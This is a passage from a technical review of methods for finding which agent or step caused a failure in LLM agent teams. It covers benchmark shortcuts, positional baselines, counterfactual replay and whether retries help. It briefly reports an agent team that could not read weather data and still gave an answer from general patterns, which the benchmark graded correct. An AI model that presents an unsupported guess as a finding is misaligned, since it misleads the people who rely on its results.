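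All four methods take little compute compared with a large judge, but the published times for ReCast (0.1 to 8.3 milliseconds per run) and OAT (7 to 16 milliseconds) don't include extracting the hidden states. For OAT, that adds about a second per run on two high-end H200 processors. If the agents run on an open-weight model, the developer can save the hidden states as the agents work. If they run on Claude or GPT, whose hidden states are not available to customers, a separate open model has to process every trace. When Jin and colleagues replaced ReCast's 27-billion-parameter reader with one of 0.8 billion, its score on Who&When fell by only three to seven points, so this separate model can be small.

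None of these methods explains its answer. In one Who&When run, the user wanted restaurants near Washington Square Park with vegan main dishes under $15. ReCast correctly ranked step 5 first, ahead of a suspicious summary at step 106. But the explanation, that the agent had searched by location alone and never checked the menus or prices, came from the human annotation. DCL would name an error mode but not the step. A developer who wants both a location and an explanation could use ReCast to choose a few steps and then have a language model or a colleague read them.

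## Do high scores show that a model found the error by reasoning?

In the museum run, a judge can tell that 4.1 million is wrong only by comparing the researcher's message at step 2 with something else, such as the user's question or the source of the figure. Xu and Gao call this a cross-step check. But a judge might also choose step 2 because errors in that collection often occur there, or because faulty messages tend to contain certain words. It would score as well as a judge that had compared the years, but it would fail on a team whose errors occur at other steps or in messages with different wording.

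Two audits from October 2026 measured how well such shortcuts work. Xu and Gao examined wording, position and scoring in Who&When Pro, AFTraj and Aegis. Naagarajan and Streif examined the position of the labelled step in Who&When and several other collections.

### When one step's wording is enough

In their simplest test, input restriction, Xu and Gao give a predictor only part of each run and check whether it still finds the label. They applied it to the 311 Who&When Pro runs by ALFAgent, a single agent that does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error.

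Their predictor is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that uses weighted counts of the words and word pairs in a step. It scores each step without using the task or any other step, then picks the one with the highest score. On tasks outside its training data, it found the labelled step in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found the step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

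The classifier relies on the agent's reasoning, the text in which the agent explains its next action. It was still right every time when given only that text, but its accuracy fell to 21.2% when that text was removed. The words it weighted most heavily as signs of an error were ordinary ones, including "already", "can", "keeps", "so" and "now". Some injected errors contain phrases that reveal them, such as "Repetitive loop", but deleting these phrases and retraining the classifier lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%.

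The same method found the error in 95.2% of the 3,276 smolagents runs. Only two of the benchmark's eight text systems, ALFAgent and smolagents, record reasoning at every step, and together they supply 57% of its text runs. Liu and colleagues' injection method makes the location of each error certain, but it can leave traces in the wording.

Some of these mistakes may be plain enough to recognise from one step. When the agent argues that a CD will do instead of a mobile phone, a careful reader can spot the mistake without the other 29 steps. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't separate plain mistakes from traces of the injection. But if most of the mistakes were plain, the judges should have found more of them. GPT-4.1 found the mistake in only eight of the 53 runs where the agent announces a loop at the faulty step, compared with 175 of the other 257 runs that have reasoning at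 that step.

### Moving the clue

ALFAgent's runs contain a second clue. The steps after the injected error have no reasoning text, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that picks this step is 99.7% accurate without using the content of the text.

A judge may not use a clue even when one exists, so Xu and Gao ran a second test, cue following, in which they moved the clue without moving the error. They filled the empty reasoning fields after the error, first with one generic sentence and then with task-related reasoning that DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote for each step. A judge that relies on where the reasoning stops should do much worse on the altered runs.

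They also fine-tuned two Qwen models on the ALFAgent labels, training each one twice with different random seeds. The table gives step-level accuracy, with both training runs where there were two:

| Judge | Original runs | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
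| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

The task-related reasoning lowered the fine-tuned judges' scores by 31 to 99 points. The word classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points on the same runs, so the new text explains only a small part of the drop. In a control, Xu and Gao added the generic sentence before the error instead of after it, and the scores of the two fine-tuned models they tested didn't fall.

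Every answer from the fine-tuned judges that became wrong moved to a step after the error. But in any training run, at most 26 of about 310 originally correct answers moved to step 30, the new last step with reasoning. A researcher who looked only for answers at step 30 would have wrongly concluded that the clue didn't matter.

On the original runs, the smaller fine-tuned model beats GPT-4.1 by 41 points, so a leaderboard would rank it far ahead. The larger model still beats GPT-4.1 after the change, scoring 64% to 69% against 54.7%. It may have learned something useful about errors, or it may rely on the classifier's wording. The experiment covers one agent system and two model sizes, so other trained judges may behave differently.

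The judges without this training lost at most 9 points. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by less than two points. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 15.1% without the reasoning text, so these judges do need it, but they don't seem to depend on its exact phrasing or on where it stops.

Model judges can be unreliable. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested several judges on 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones. The GPT-6 judges answered "no mistake" on only one of the failed runs, but they flagged a mistake in eight of the ten successful ones. Some of those flags may be correct, because an agent can recover from a mistake. Judges also disagreed about which step contained the mistake. GPT-5.5 and o3, the most similar pair, chose the same step in 21 of the 57 runs, and three judges from different model families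 all agreed in only three runs.

### A tie that depends on the mixture of failures

AFTraj comes from *AgentForesight* (2026), a study of early warning. A method receives each run turn by turn and must raise an alarm when it detects a failure. The method's prediction is the turn it identifies as the cause in its first alarm. The test set has 163 failures, 108 injected and 55 natural.

Xu and Gao compared four untrained language models with two trained classifiers. One, a word classifier, receives only the current turn. The other uses Qwen3-8B's hidden states, which reflect every turn so far.

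| Method | Injected | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Hidden-state classifier | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9% | 50.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier each found 82 of the 163 errors, but only 36 were the same, so each found 46 that the other missed. The third test, residual accuracy, measures how often a judge is right where the simple predictor is wrong. GPT-4.1 found 56.8% of the 81 errors that the word classifier missed, so it clearly detects something that the words of a single turn don't reveal.

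The tie comes from the proportion of injected failures. If w is that proportion, the word classifier's lead over GPT-4.1 in percentage points is:

lead = 17.6w − 34.5(1 − w)

The lead is zero when w is about 66.2%, and w is 66.3% in the test set. With equal numbers of injected and natural failures, GPT-4.1 would score 51.3% and the classifier 42.9%. Xu and Gao call this fourth test aggregation, which means keeping every prediction and recomputing the score with other weights or another metric. Changing the weights also reverses the order at the top of the table, where the hidden-state classifier leads DeepSeek V4 Pro only if injected failures make up more than 63% of the test.

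The type of task may explain part of the difference between injected and natural failures. *AgentForesight* produced 333 maths failures and 247 coding failures by injection, because successful runs in those fields are plentiful and easier to corrupt in a controlled way. Every coding failure in the test set is injected, while most failures on general agent tasks are natural. On the 68 general agent failures alone, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be chance. The classifiers also trained on about twice as many injected failures as natural ones, so they had more opportunity to learn what injected errors look like.

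For a developer, the natural failures matter more, and there all four language models beat both classifiers.

### Blaming every agent

In Aegis, the answer is a set of agents, and the usual score is micro-F1. It can be written as:

micro-F1 = 2 × correct names / (names given + names in the labels)

Suppose the museum team, which has four agents, fails three times. One judge names particular agents, while a fixed rule blames all four every time:

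| Run | Agents in the label | Judge's answer | Blame-everyone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Researcher | All four |
| 2 | Verifier | Verifier | All four |
| 3 | Researcher, verifier | Orchestrator, calculator | All four |

The labels contain four names. The judge gives four names and gets two right, so its micro-F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 50%. The rule gives twelve names and gets four right, so its micro-F1 is 2 × 4 / (12 + 4), also 50%. The rule matches the judge's score despite giving eight wrong names because it finds every faulty agent. Exact-set accuracy, the share of runs in which the answer matches the whole label, is two out of three for the judge and zero for the rule.

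Xu and Gao found the same pattern on 600 Aegis runs:

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 20.7% |
| Blame every agent | 37.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |

The rule's recall is below 100% because some names in the labels don't match the names in the runs. Correcting differences in capitalization and spacing gives GPT-4.1 a small lead over the rule in micro-F1, 67.3% to 62.9%, and leaves its lead in exact sets at about 19 points. The rule scores higher than GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's macro-F1, which averages over agent names.

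These figures cast doubt on one of the more encouraging results for VerifyMAS, the method that checks a list of possible errors. With GPT-4.1, it names agents on Aegis-Bench with 40.6% precision and 63.9% recall, which is close to the result of blaming every agent. The comparison is loose because the public Aegis data has changed between releases. An exact-set score would show whether VerifyMAS picks out the faulty agents or mostly accuses more agents.

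Exact-set accuracy gives no credit to a judge that names two of three faulty agents, although a developer could use that answer. The labels from Kong and colleagues may also include agents whose injected errors didn't contribute to the failure. Precision, recall and exact-set accuracy together describe a judge's performance better than any one of them alone.

### Always naming the last step

A positional baseline names the same place in every run, such as the first, middle or last step. Naming the last step can work very well when most failures are omissions, which are labelled where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on three sets of τ-bench failures, alongside a method of their own that picks the step whose internal activations differ most from those in successful runs:

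| Agent and task | Failed runs | Always name the last step | Activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, shop | 110 | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |

The rule's success is partly trivial. In 14 of the smaller model's 34 airline failures, the agent took only one action, so every rule gives the right step.

A GPT-4o judge also did worse than the rule on all three sets, usually because it looked for an early cause. In the longer runs by the 70B agent, it chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases. Much of this difference comes from how the error is defined. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that an omission is labeled at the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B ones, but it still didn't beat the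 rule.

The next test used only the 38 failed runs in which replay confirmed that a particular step made the goal unreachable. The best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. Random guessing does this well because many of the runs are very short. The sample is too small to rank attribution methods, but it supports the conclusion that the last-step rule succeeds because of the labelling convention.

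A step's position also helps locate the error in Who&When Pro, where the errors are injected and no such convention applies. Xu and Gao tested a rule that names either the last or the second-to-last step, whichever works better for each agent system. The rule was right in 51.4% of the text runs overall and 78.8% of the MathChat runs, but in only two of the 311 ALFAgent runs.

Jin and colleagues tested only two rules of this kind on Who&When Pro, naming the first step (7.4%) and choosing at random. GPT-5.6 Luna's 33.3% with the all-at-once prompt beats both, but is well below what naming a late step would score on the full text benchmark. The step-by-step prompt's 63.6% is only 12 points above that late-step score.

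Averaged over the two agent systems in the video runs, a rule that always names the final step was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 59.8% of the time. For EVA, GPT-4.1 named the final step in 744 of 748 runs, so it found only two of the 348 errors that occurred one step earlier. For DeepVideoDiscovery, it found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, but it also missed 39 of the 123 that the rule found, so the 27 don't suggest real skill.

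### Measuring the gain over position

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best positional rule instead of its raw accuracy:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

They choose the best of the three rules on half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average the result over many random splits. This keeps them from choosing a rule that only happens to suit the runs it is scored on. They then calculate a confidence interval, since a small gain may be due to chance. The calculation needs only the method's predictions and the labelled steps and run lengths that benchmarks already publish.

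For published systems that they couldn't run, they used the reported accuracies on Who&When. The best positional rule in these calculations was naming the first step on the algorithm-generated runs (15.9%) and the last step on the hand-crafted ones (12.1%). The table shows each system's gain in percentage points, with its 95% interval:

| System | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
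| RAFFLES | +35.7 (25 to 46) | +15.5 (2 to 29) |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the task's answer | +27.0 (16 to 37) | not compared |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | +21.4 (11 to 32) | +8.6 (−5 to 21) |
| CORRECT | +22.2 (12 to 33) | +5.1 (−7 to 17) |
| CHIEF | not compared | +17.2 (2 to 31) |
| Best original Who&When method | +9.5 (−1 to 19) | −3.4 (−14 to 7) |

Six of the ten results are clearly above the baseline. Bakish and colleagues list a lower accuracy for RAFFLES, which would reduce its gain on the hand-crafted runs to only about 10 points.

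The three rules are also a rather weak baseline. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best original method with GPT-4o. Measured against this second-step rule, the gain of Naagarajan and Streif's GPT-4o judge on those runs falls from 14 points to 4. RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT still beat the rule by at least 11 points.

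Current models also score well above fixed-step rules. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several models directly on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the algorithm-generated runs and Claude Opus 5 in 50.8%. Both found it in 35.7% of the hand-crafted runs. The best fixed-step rule in Naagarajan and Streif's audit, which always names the ninth step, is right on 13.4% of hand-crafted runs. Zheng and colleagues' hand-crafted runs averaged 29 steps, compared with the usual 52, so the models' scores may be higher than they would be on the full set.

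The main claim of that study, by Zheng and colleagues, is that models contain the right answer but fail to express it. This is harder to assess without a positional baseline. The study trained linear probes, simple classifiers that score a step from a model's hidden state, and these located errors better than the model's own answers did. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best prompt found 14.3% of the erroneous steps in the algorithm-generated runs, and the probe found 47.6%. Part of this gap may come from where errors tend to occur. The probe was trained on Who&When labels, and a hidden state can reflect how far into the text a step comes, so the probe could have learned that errors often fall on the second step. That pattern can't account for all of the 47.6%, but comparing the probe with the second-step rule on the same runs would show how much of the probe's accuracy is left to explain.

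A method can also beat a position-based rule by a wide margin without checking one step against another. Xu and Gao's word classifier, which makes no such check, beats the final-or-penultimate rule by 99 points on ALFAgent. Naagarajan and Streif's measure can show that a method uses the content of a run, while Xu and Gao's tests help show what kind of content it uses.

### Which earlier results hold up

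The very high scores on injected failures, such as ReCast's 91.4% on Who&When Pro, are the weakest evidence of reasoning. A classifier that scores each step separately finds 95.2% of the errors in smolagents runs, which make up about half of the text benchmark, so a method can score high there without tracing an error through a run. ReCast's score on AFTraj has a similar problem, because two-thirds of AFTraj's failures are injected and Jin and colleagues don't report them separately from the natural ones.

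ReCast scores lower on the natural failures in Who&When, but these results are more informative because they are far above those of any fixed-step rule. Even there, ReCast may not need to compare steps much. When Jin and colleagues replaced the network that processes the whole run with one that scores each step separately, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. The separate scores could still depend on comparisons between steps, because the language model had already processed the earlier steps when it produced each step's hidden state.

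AgenTracer-8B's improvement on the algorithm-generated runs is still valid, but its result on the hand-crafted runs isn't clearly better than naming the last step. GPT-4o's original step-level scores now look weaker than they did in 2025, when Zhang and colleagues compared them only with random choice.

Neither audit tested the models that Kong and colleagues trained on Aegis, so neither shows that those models rely on clues. The supervised version of Qwen2.5-14B had a micro-F1 of 76.5 for naming agents, far higher than the score for blaming every agent in Xu and Gao's test. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 49.7, about the same as blaming every agent, though the comparison is again uncertain because the data came from different releases. Both versions gained much less on Who&When, which could be because they rely on the manipulator's wording or because the agents and tasks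 were unfamiliar. Rewriting the injected messages without changing their errors and retesting the trained models would help to separate these explanations.

Both audits take the published labels as correct, so they count a judge as wrong when it names a different but defensible step. Xu and Gao also used only GPT-4.1 as the judge on Aegis and the video runs. Most of Naagarajan and Streif's own runs come from single agents on older models. For several published systems, they had only the reported accuracies and not the individual predictions.

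Benchmark designers can make some of these shortcuts less useful. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* includes versions of its injected maths failures with errors concentrated in the first, middle or last third of the run. Training a judge on early errors and testing it on late ones would show whether it depends on position. The wording of injected errors is harder to control because every one has to come from some prompt or model, so natural failures are the safer test.

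## Can a suspected cause be tested by running the team again?

Counterfactual replay can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. A developer restores the team to its state just before the step, replaces the agent's action, lets the team continue and compares the new outcome with the old one. A judge that reads a trace can only predict the new outcome. *AgenTracer* uses replay to label training runs, but a developer can also use it to check a diagnosis.

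To test step 2 of the museum run, the developer restores the team to its state after the orchestrator's plan, replaces the step 2 message with one that gives the correct figure of 4.6 million, and lets the agents continue. To test step 4, the developer keeps both of the researcher's figures, including the wrong one, and replaces the verifier's approval with a message stating that museum A's figure is for 2022. The researcher can then correct that figure.

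A program can restore the earlier state in two common ways. It can save a checkpoint, or snapshot of the system, at every step and load the one it needs, or it can restart the team and feed it the recorded results. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a replay system that takes the second approach. Whenever an agent calls a language model or a tool, SymTrace checks that the request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded reply. If a request differs, the replay stops. From the changed step onward, models and tools respond live.

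### Why a single success proves little

Suppose the developer suspects step 3, where the researcher reported museum B's figure correctly. The developer rewords that message, runs the team from there and gets 1.6 million. The new wording may not have caused this result, because the verifier also ran again and may have noticed the wrong year this time. If the verifier notices it in 20% of runs, a useless change will seem to work that often. A developer who allows three attempts will see at least one success about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

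Control reruns of the original action, like those in Canale and Soulis's formula, guard against this mistake. With ten continuations of each kind, the earlier example for step 2 might extend to the other steps like this:

| Step | Change | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Researcher reports 4.6 million | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.7 |
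| 3 | Researcher rewords its report on museum B | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Verifier points out the wrong year | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.8 |

The change at step 3 produced only one more success, which could easily be due to chance. The corrections at steps 2 and 4 both work. The slightly larger effect at step 4 doesn't make the verifier more responsible, because the two effects are measured against different controls. The verifier can still catch the researcher's mistake when the step 2 control repeats it, but not when the step 4 control repeats the verifier's approval.

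Real teams can vary even more than this. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs on web tasks and repeated each one three times with the same settings, including a temperature of 0. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed. Failed runs changed outcome less often. When they restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, with up to three attempts each, only 6.9% succeeded.

They also compared interventions at different steps of the failed runs. Intervening at a step where a judge had detected symptoms of failure, with an instruction based on those symptoms, led to success in 20.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a random step and 1.3% for the last step. Replaying part of a run therefore isn't enough to repair it. But the random-step interventions also lacked the evidence about what had gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing a better step rather than giving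 better advice.

### Testing hypotheses with DoVer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, turned to replay partly because they doubted the published labels. They reviewed the 29 GAIA runs in the hand-crafted part of Who&When and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the team had tried several plans, each with its own possible point of failure. DoVer therefore tests each attempt separately:

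1. A language model splits the run into trials, each of which begins when the team makes a new plan.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
3. The model turns this hypothesis into an edit of the orchestrator's plan or of an instruction to another agent.
4. A program loads the checkpoint before that point, applies the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times.

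DoVer edits only what the orchestrator writes, so it couldn't put 4.6 million into the museum researcher's message. It might instead change the orchestrator's instruction to "Report the 2023 figure and quote the year given in the source."

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two, DoVer checks whether those reruns came closer to a solution. The hypothesis is partly validated if they reached at least one more milestone, and refuted if they didn't. All other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents failed to follow the new instruction. With GPT-4o running the teams, the results were:

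| Tasks | Trials tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

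In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that the web agent could not find a data file about train passengers. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the team failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article. The agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead, so the hypothesis may still have been right. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

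The test's main weakness is that it lacks a control. Ma and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original failure, but it would be fairer to compare them with reruns from the same checkpoint that keep the original message. If a team recovered unaided in 25% of reruns, about 16% of useless edits would still succeed in at least two of three reruns, which is roughly the share of hypotheses validated on the Who&When tasks. If it recovered in 5%, fewer than 1% of useless edits would pass. The true rate may be closer to 5%. In tests by Luan and colleagues, Magentic-One recovered from only 8.8% of its failures within three full reruns, though on other tasks and with another model. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model criticises and improves the final answer, and neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When.

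### Comparing many runs of the same task

A developer can also repeat the whole task many times, without correcting anything, and look for actions that accompany failure. Spectrum analysis does this for ordinary software and microservices. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agent teams in a method called FAMAS.

FAMAS runs the failed task 20 more times. Agents rarely repeat a message word for word, so a language model summarises each step as an agent, an action and the resulting state, and then groups equivalent summaries across runs. For each action in the original failure, FAMAS starts from an older formula called Kulczynski2:

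K = ½ × [f / F + f / (f + s)]

Here F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. An action scores high if most failed runs contain it and most runs that contain it fail. FAMAS then adjusts this score for how agents behave:

score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

β is the action's share of everything that agent did across the runs, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which it took the action. α is 1 if the action occurs once in the original failure and rises if it occurs more often. FAMAS also gives less weight in K to runs that repeat the action.

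Suppose the museum team has attempted its task ten times, taking six steps each time, and failed six times. In one of the four successes, the researcher reported 4.1 million but the verifier corrected the figure.

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | K | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator plans the work | 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Researcher reports 4.1 million | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.73 |
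| Verifier approves without checking the year | 5 | 3 | 0.73 | 2.36 |
| Calculator subtracts 3.0 from 4.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.06 |

K ranks the calculator's wrong subtraction first, although the researcher's mistake caused it. The subtraction accompanies failure more reliably than the researcher's mistake does, because the verifier once stopped the mistake before it reached the calculator. The full score ranks the orchestrator's sound plan first, because the orchestrator makes that plan in every run. Both rankings measure association, and neither tests what would happen if an agent acted differently.

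FAMAS does better on long runs in which agents repeat themselves. With the published settings, an action that occurs twice in the original failure has an α of about 7.6, which outweighs everything else in the formula. This helps when a team keeps retrying the same bad search, as in a Magentic-One run where an agent searched with an inaccurate description at step 3 and again at step 21. On Who&When, FAMAS found the faulty action in 41.4% of the hand-crafted runs and 23.8% of the much shorter algorithm-generated ones. These results aren't quite comparable with the step-level accuracy of other methods, because one grouped action can cover several steps.

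The method also needs both successful and failed reruns. If all the reruns fail, K depends only on how common an action is. Tarantula, another older formula that Ge and colleagues tried, correctly identified no faulty actions in the algorithm-generated runs, which they attribute to its reliance on successful runs. Cutting the reruns from 20 to 5 reduced the number of faulty actions found from 54 to an average of 46, so a developer with little time could use fewer reruns and keep most of the benefit.

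### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

Canale and Soulis score each diagnosis in ReplayRCA by how much its correction improves on the control. The agents in ReplayRCA's simulated shop must work out compensation for late deliveries, carry out a product recall or record damaged stock. Each task contains traps, such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. At the hardest level, some information appears only in images.

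The researchers kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, counting the original run. They also restarted each run from its first irreversible action and dropped the run if the agent recovered in more than one of five continuations. This left 62 single-agent failures, which averaged 66 steps. Each of thirteen models then proposed one correction per run.

The control has to start from the same step because the chance of recovery depends on where the run restarts. Agents in the retained runs recovered 3.5% of the time on average when restarted from the first irreversible action, compared with 27.7% from a random step. A later restart often preserves correct work and leaves less to get wrong. In one run, a model proposed a different refund as a correction at step 42. All five continuations with that refund failed, while three of five with the original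 refund succeeded.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. These scores don't establish a ranking, since none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, at which Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

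Always choosing the last step works well on labelled omissions but poorly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose which step to change and 28.1 when it had to change the last one. The models' overall success is encouraging because they had to find a useful change in a long trace of natural mistakes. However, all the failures come from one simulated environment, and 41 of them come from a single small model.

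### Knowing the kind of failure but not the step

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system that improves an agent's prompts, tools and workflow by testing changes before adopting them. Their replay study measured how well a language model diagnoses failures by reading. They injected single faults into 297 successful software repairs by one agent and replayed the altered runs. Just over a third of the 3,868 injections made the run fail, and the model diagnosed 1,354 of these failures.

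The model's list of possible fault types, which had 2.9 entries on average, included the right one in 98.7% of the runs, and its first choice was right in 62.0%. It named the exact step in 36.9% and came within one step in 57.3%. Steps were harder to identify than fault types partly because a run has far more steps than there are types of fault. Accuracy also depended on the fault. The model found the exact step in 95.6% of runs with corrupted tool arguments, but when the fault made the agent finish too early, it named the message after the correct one in all 169 cases.

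Locating the mistake was harder still in 208 failed runs with human labels. The model's first choice was one of the labelled steps in 22.6% of the runs, compared with 9.7% for a randomly chosen step.

Replaying failed runs helped reveal what reading them missed. Wang and colleagues reran failed traces with some of the steps removed, and accepted a shorter version only if it failed exactly the same tests as the original. This cut the median failed run from 129 steps to 8. They also had the model correct the step it suspected in 298 natural failures. One correction rescued 50.3% of these runs, and up to five rescued 67.1%. Each repair also had to work in a second replay, which makes luck a less likely explanation than it would be after a single success. An agent that recovers unaided 20% of the time would do so twice in a row only 4% of the time.

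### How faithfully can a program restore a run?

A replay tests the original run only if the restored state matches the original one. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, checked this for 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They reran each agent's recorded code unchanged, without calling a language model. They did this first with the declared settings, then with the random-number generator also reset before every interaction. A run counted as restored only if it matched in two separate attempts.

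| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches with the declared settings were in the text of login tokens, the temporary codes that prove a user has signed in. The final database and test result were usually the same. That may be good enough for recorded code, but a live agent reads the printed output and might respond to a difference in it.

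Reconstructions that match on all three checks can still behave differently later. In one run, both reconstructions passed every check. When Liu and Lu sent each the same password-reset request, both gave the same reply but stored different reset codes, because their random-number generators were at different points. In another test on that run, a program logged out and then tried to create a playlist with an earlier login token. One reconstruction accepted the request and the other rejected it.

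Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem with snapshots of a test environment whose tools fail at random. They restored 24 states and continued from each with a fixed set of rules. The continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool-failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the program restored that too, all 24 continuations matched the original.

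These differences never changed the final grade in that experiment, but it used no language model, so it is unclear how much they would affect an agent's success. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should measure how closely a restored run agrees with an unaltered original before drawing conclusions from it. They found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay. Canale and Soulis check their restorations by confirming that every earlier tool result is identical, but this is easier in a simulation without randomness.

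### Cost and actions that agents can't undo

Testing every step of a 52-step run, with ten corrected and ten control continuations for each, would take 1,040 continuations, so a developer will usually need a judge to choose a few suspected steps first, as DoVer does. FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure, and more than four hours for the hand-crafted runs. Canale and Soulis used small models as their agents partly because continuations with a leading model would take ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

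Restoring the agents' memory also doesn't recall an email or reverse a bank transfer. ReplayRCA can restore its shop because the customers, orders and refunds exist only as data in a program. A company whose agents act on real accounts would need a test copy of the systems that hold them. SymTrace returns the recorded results of actions before the changed step instead of repeating them, but later tool calls reach live services. In one replay, Wikipedia had received too many requests and rejected one that had worked in the original run.

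### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Even with good controls and a faithful restoration, a successful correction shows only that the change could prevent the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount at step 40 would prevent the failure. A developer who makes only the later correction can expect the agent to skip the policy again.

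A full rerun can be even more misleading, because the team can succeed without fixing the original problem. Luan and colleagues describe a team that had to calculate how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The team couldn't get the data it needed from the weather pages it opened. On a rerun it still couldn't read the data, but it answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted as correct, while admitting that it had relied on general historical patterns.

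## Does attribution make agent teams more reliable?

If a team fails, receives a diagnosis and then succeeds, it may have succeeded because it got another attempt. As with replay, the developer needs a control, in which the same team gets the same number of attempts but no diagnosis. To test whether the content of the diagnosis matters, the developer can add two more groups of runs, one where the team receives generic advice, such as "check your work carefully", and one where it receives a diagnosis from a different failure.

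Retrying failed tasks can noticeably raise a team's success rate, even if nobody diagnoses the failures. Suppose a team solves 60% of its tasks, and each new attempt at a failed task succeeds 14% of the time. With up to three more attempts at each failed task, the team would solve about 75% of its tasks.

Luan and colleagues made part of this comparison. Plain reruns succeeded on 6.9% of the runs that had failed. With the same number of attempts, asking the team to reflect on its failed answer succeeded on 4.3%, and guidance from a separate critic agent succeeded on 3.7%. Plain reruns also did best in each of the three frameworks, so generic feedback gave the teams no advantage over plain reruns.

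The symptom-based intervention was more specific and rescued 20.1%. Its judge looked for four symptoms: a violated constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between plan and action. This is good evidence that specific information helps, but the judge didn't have to find the decisive error, and the experiment had no comparison group that received a wrong diagnosis.

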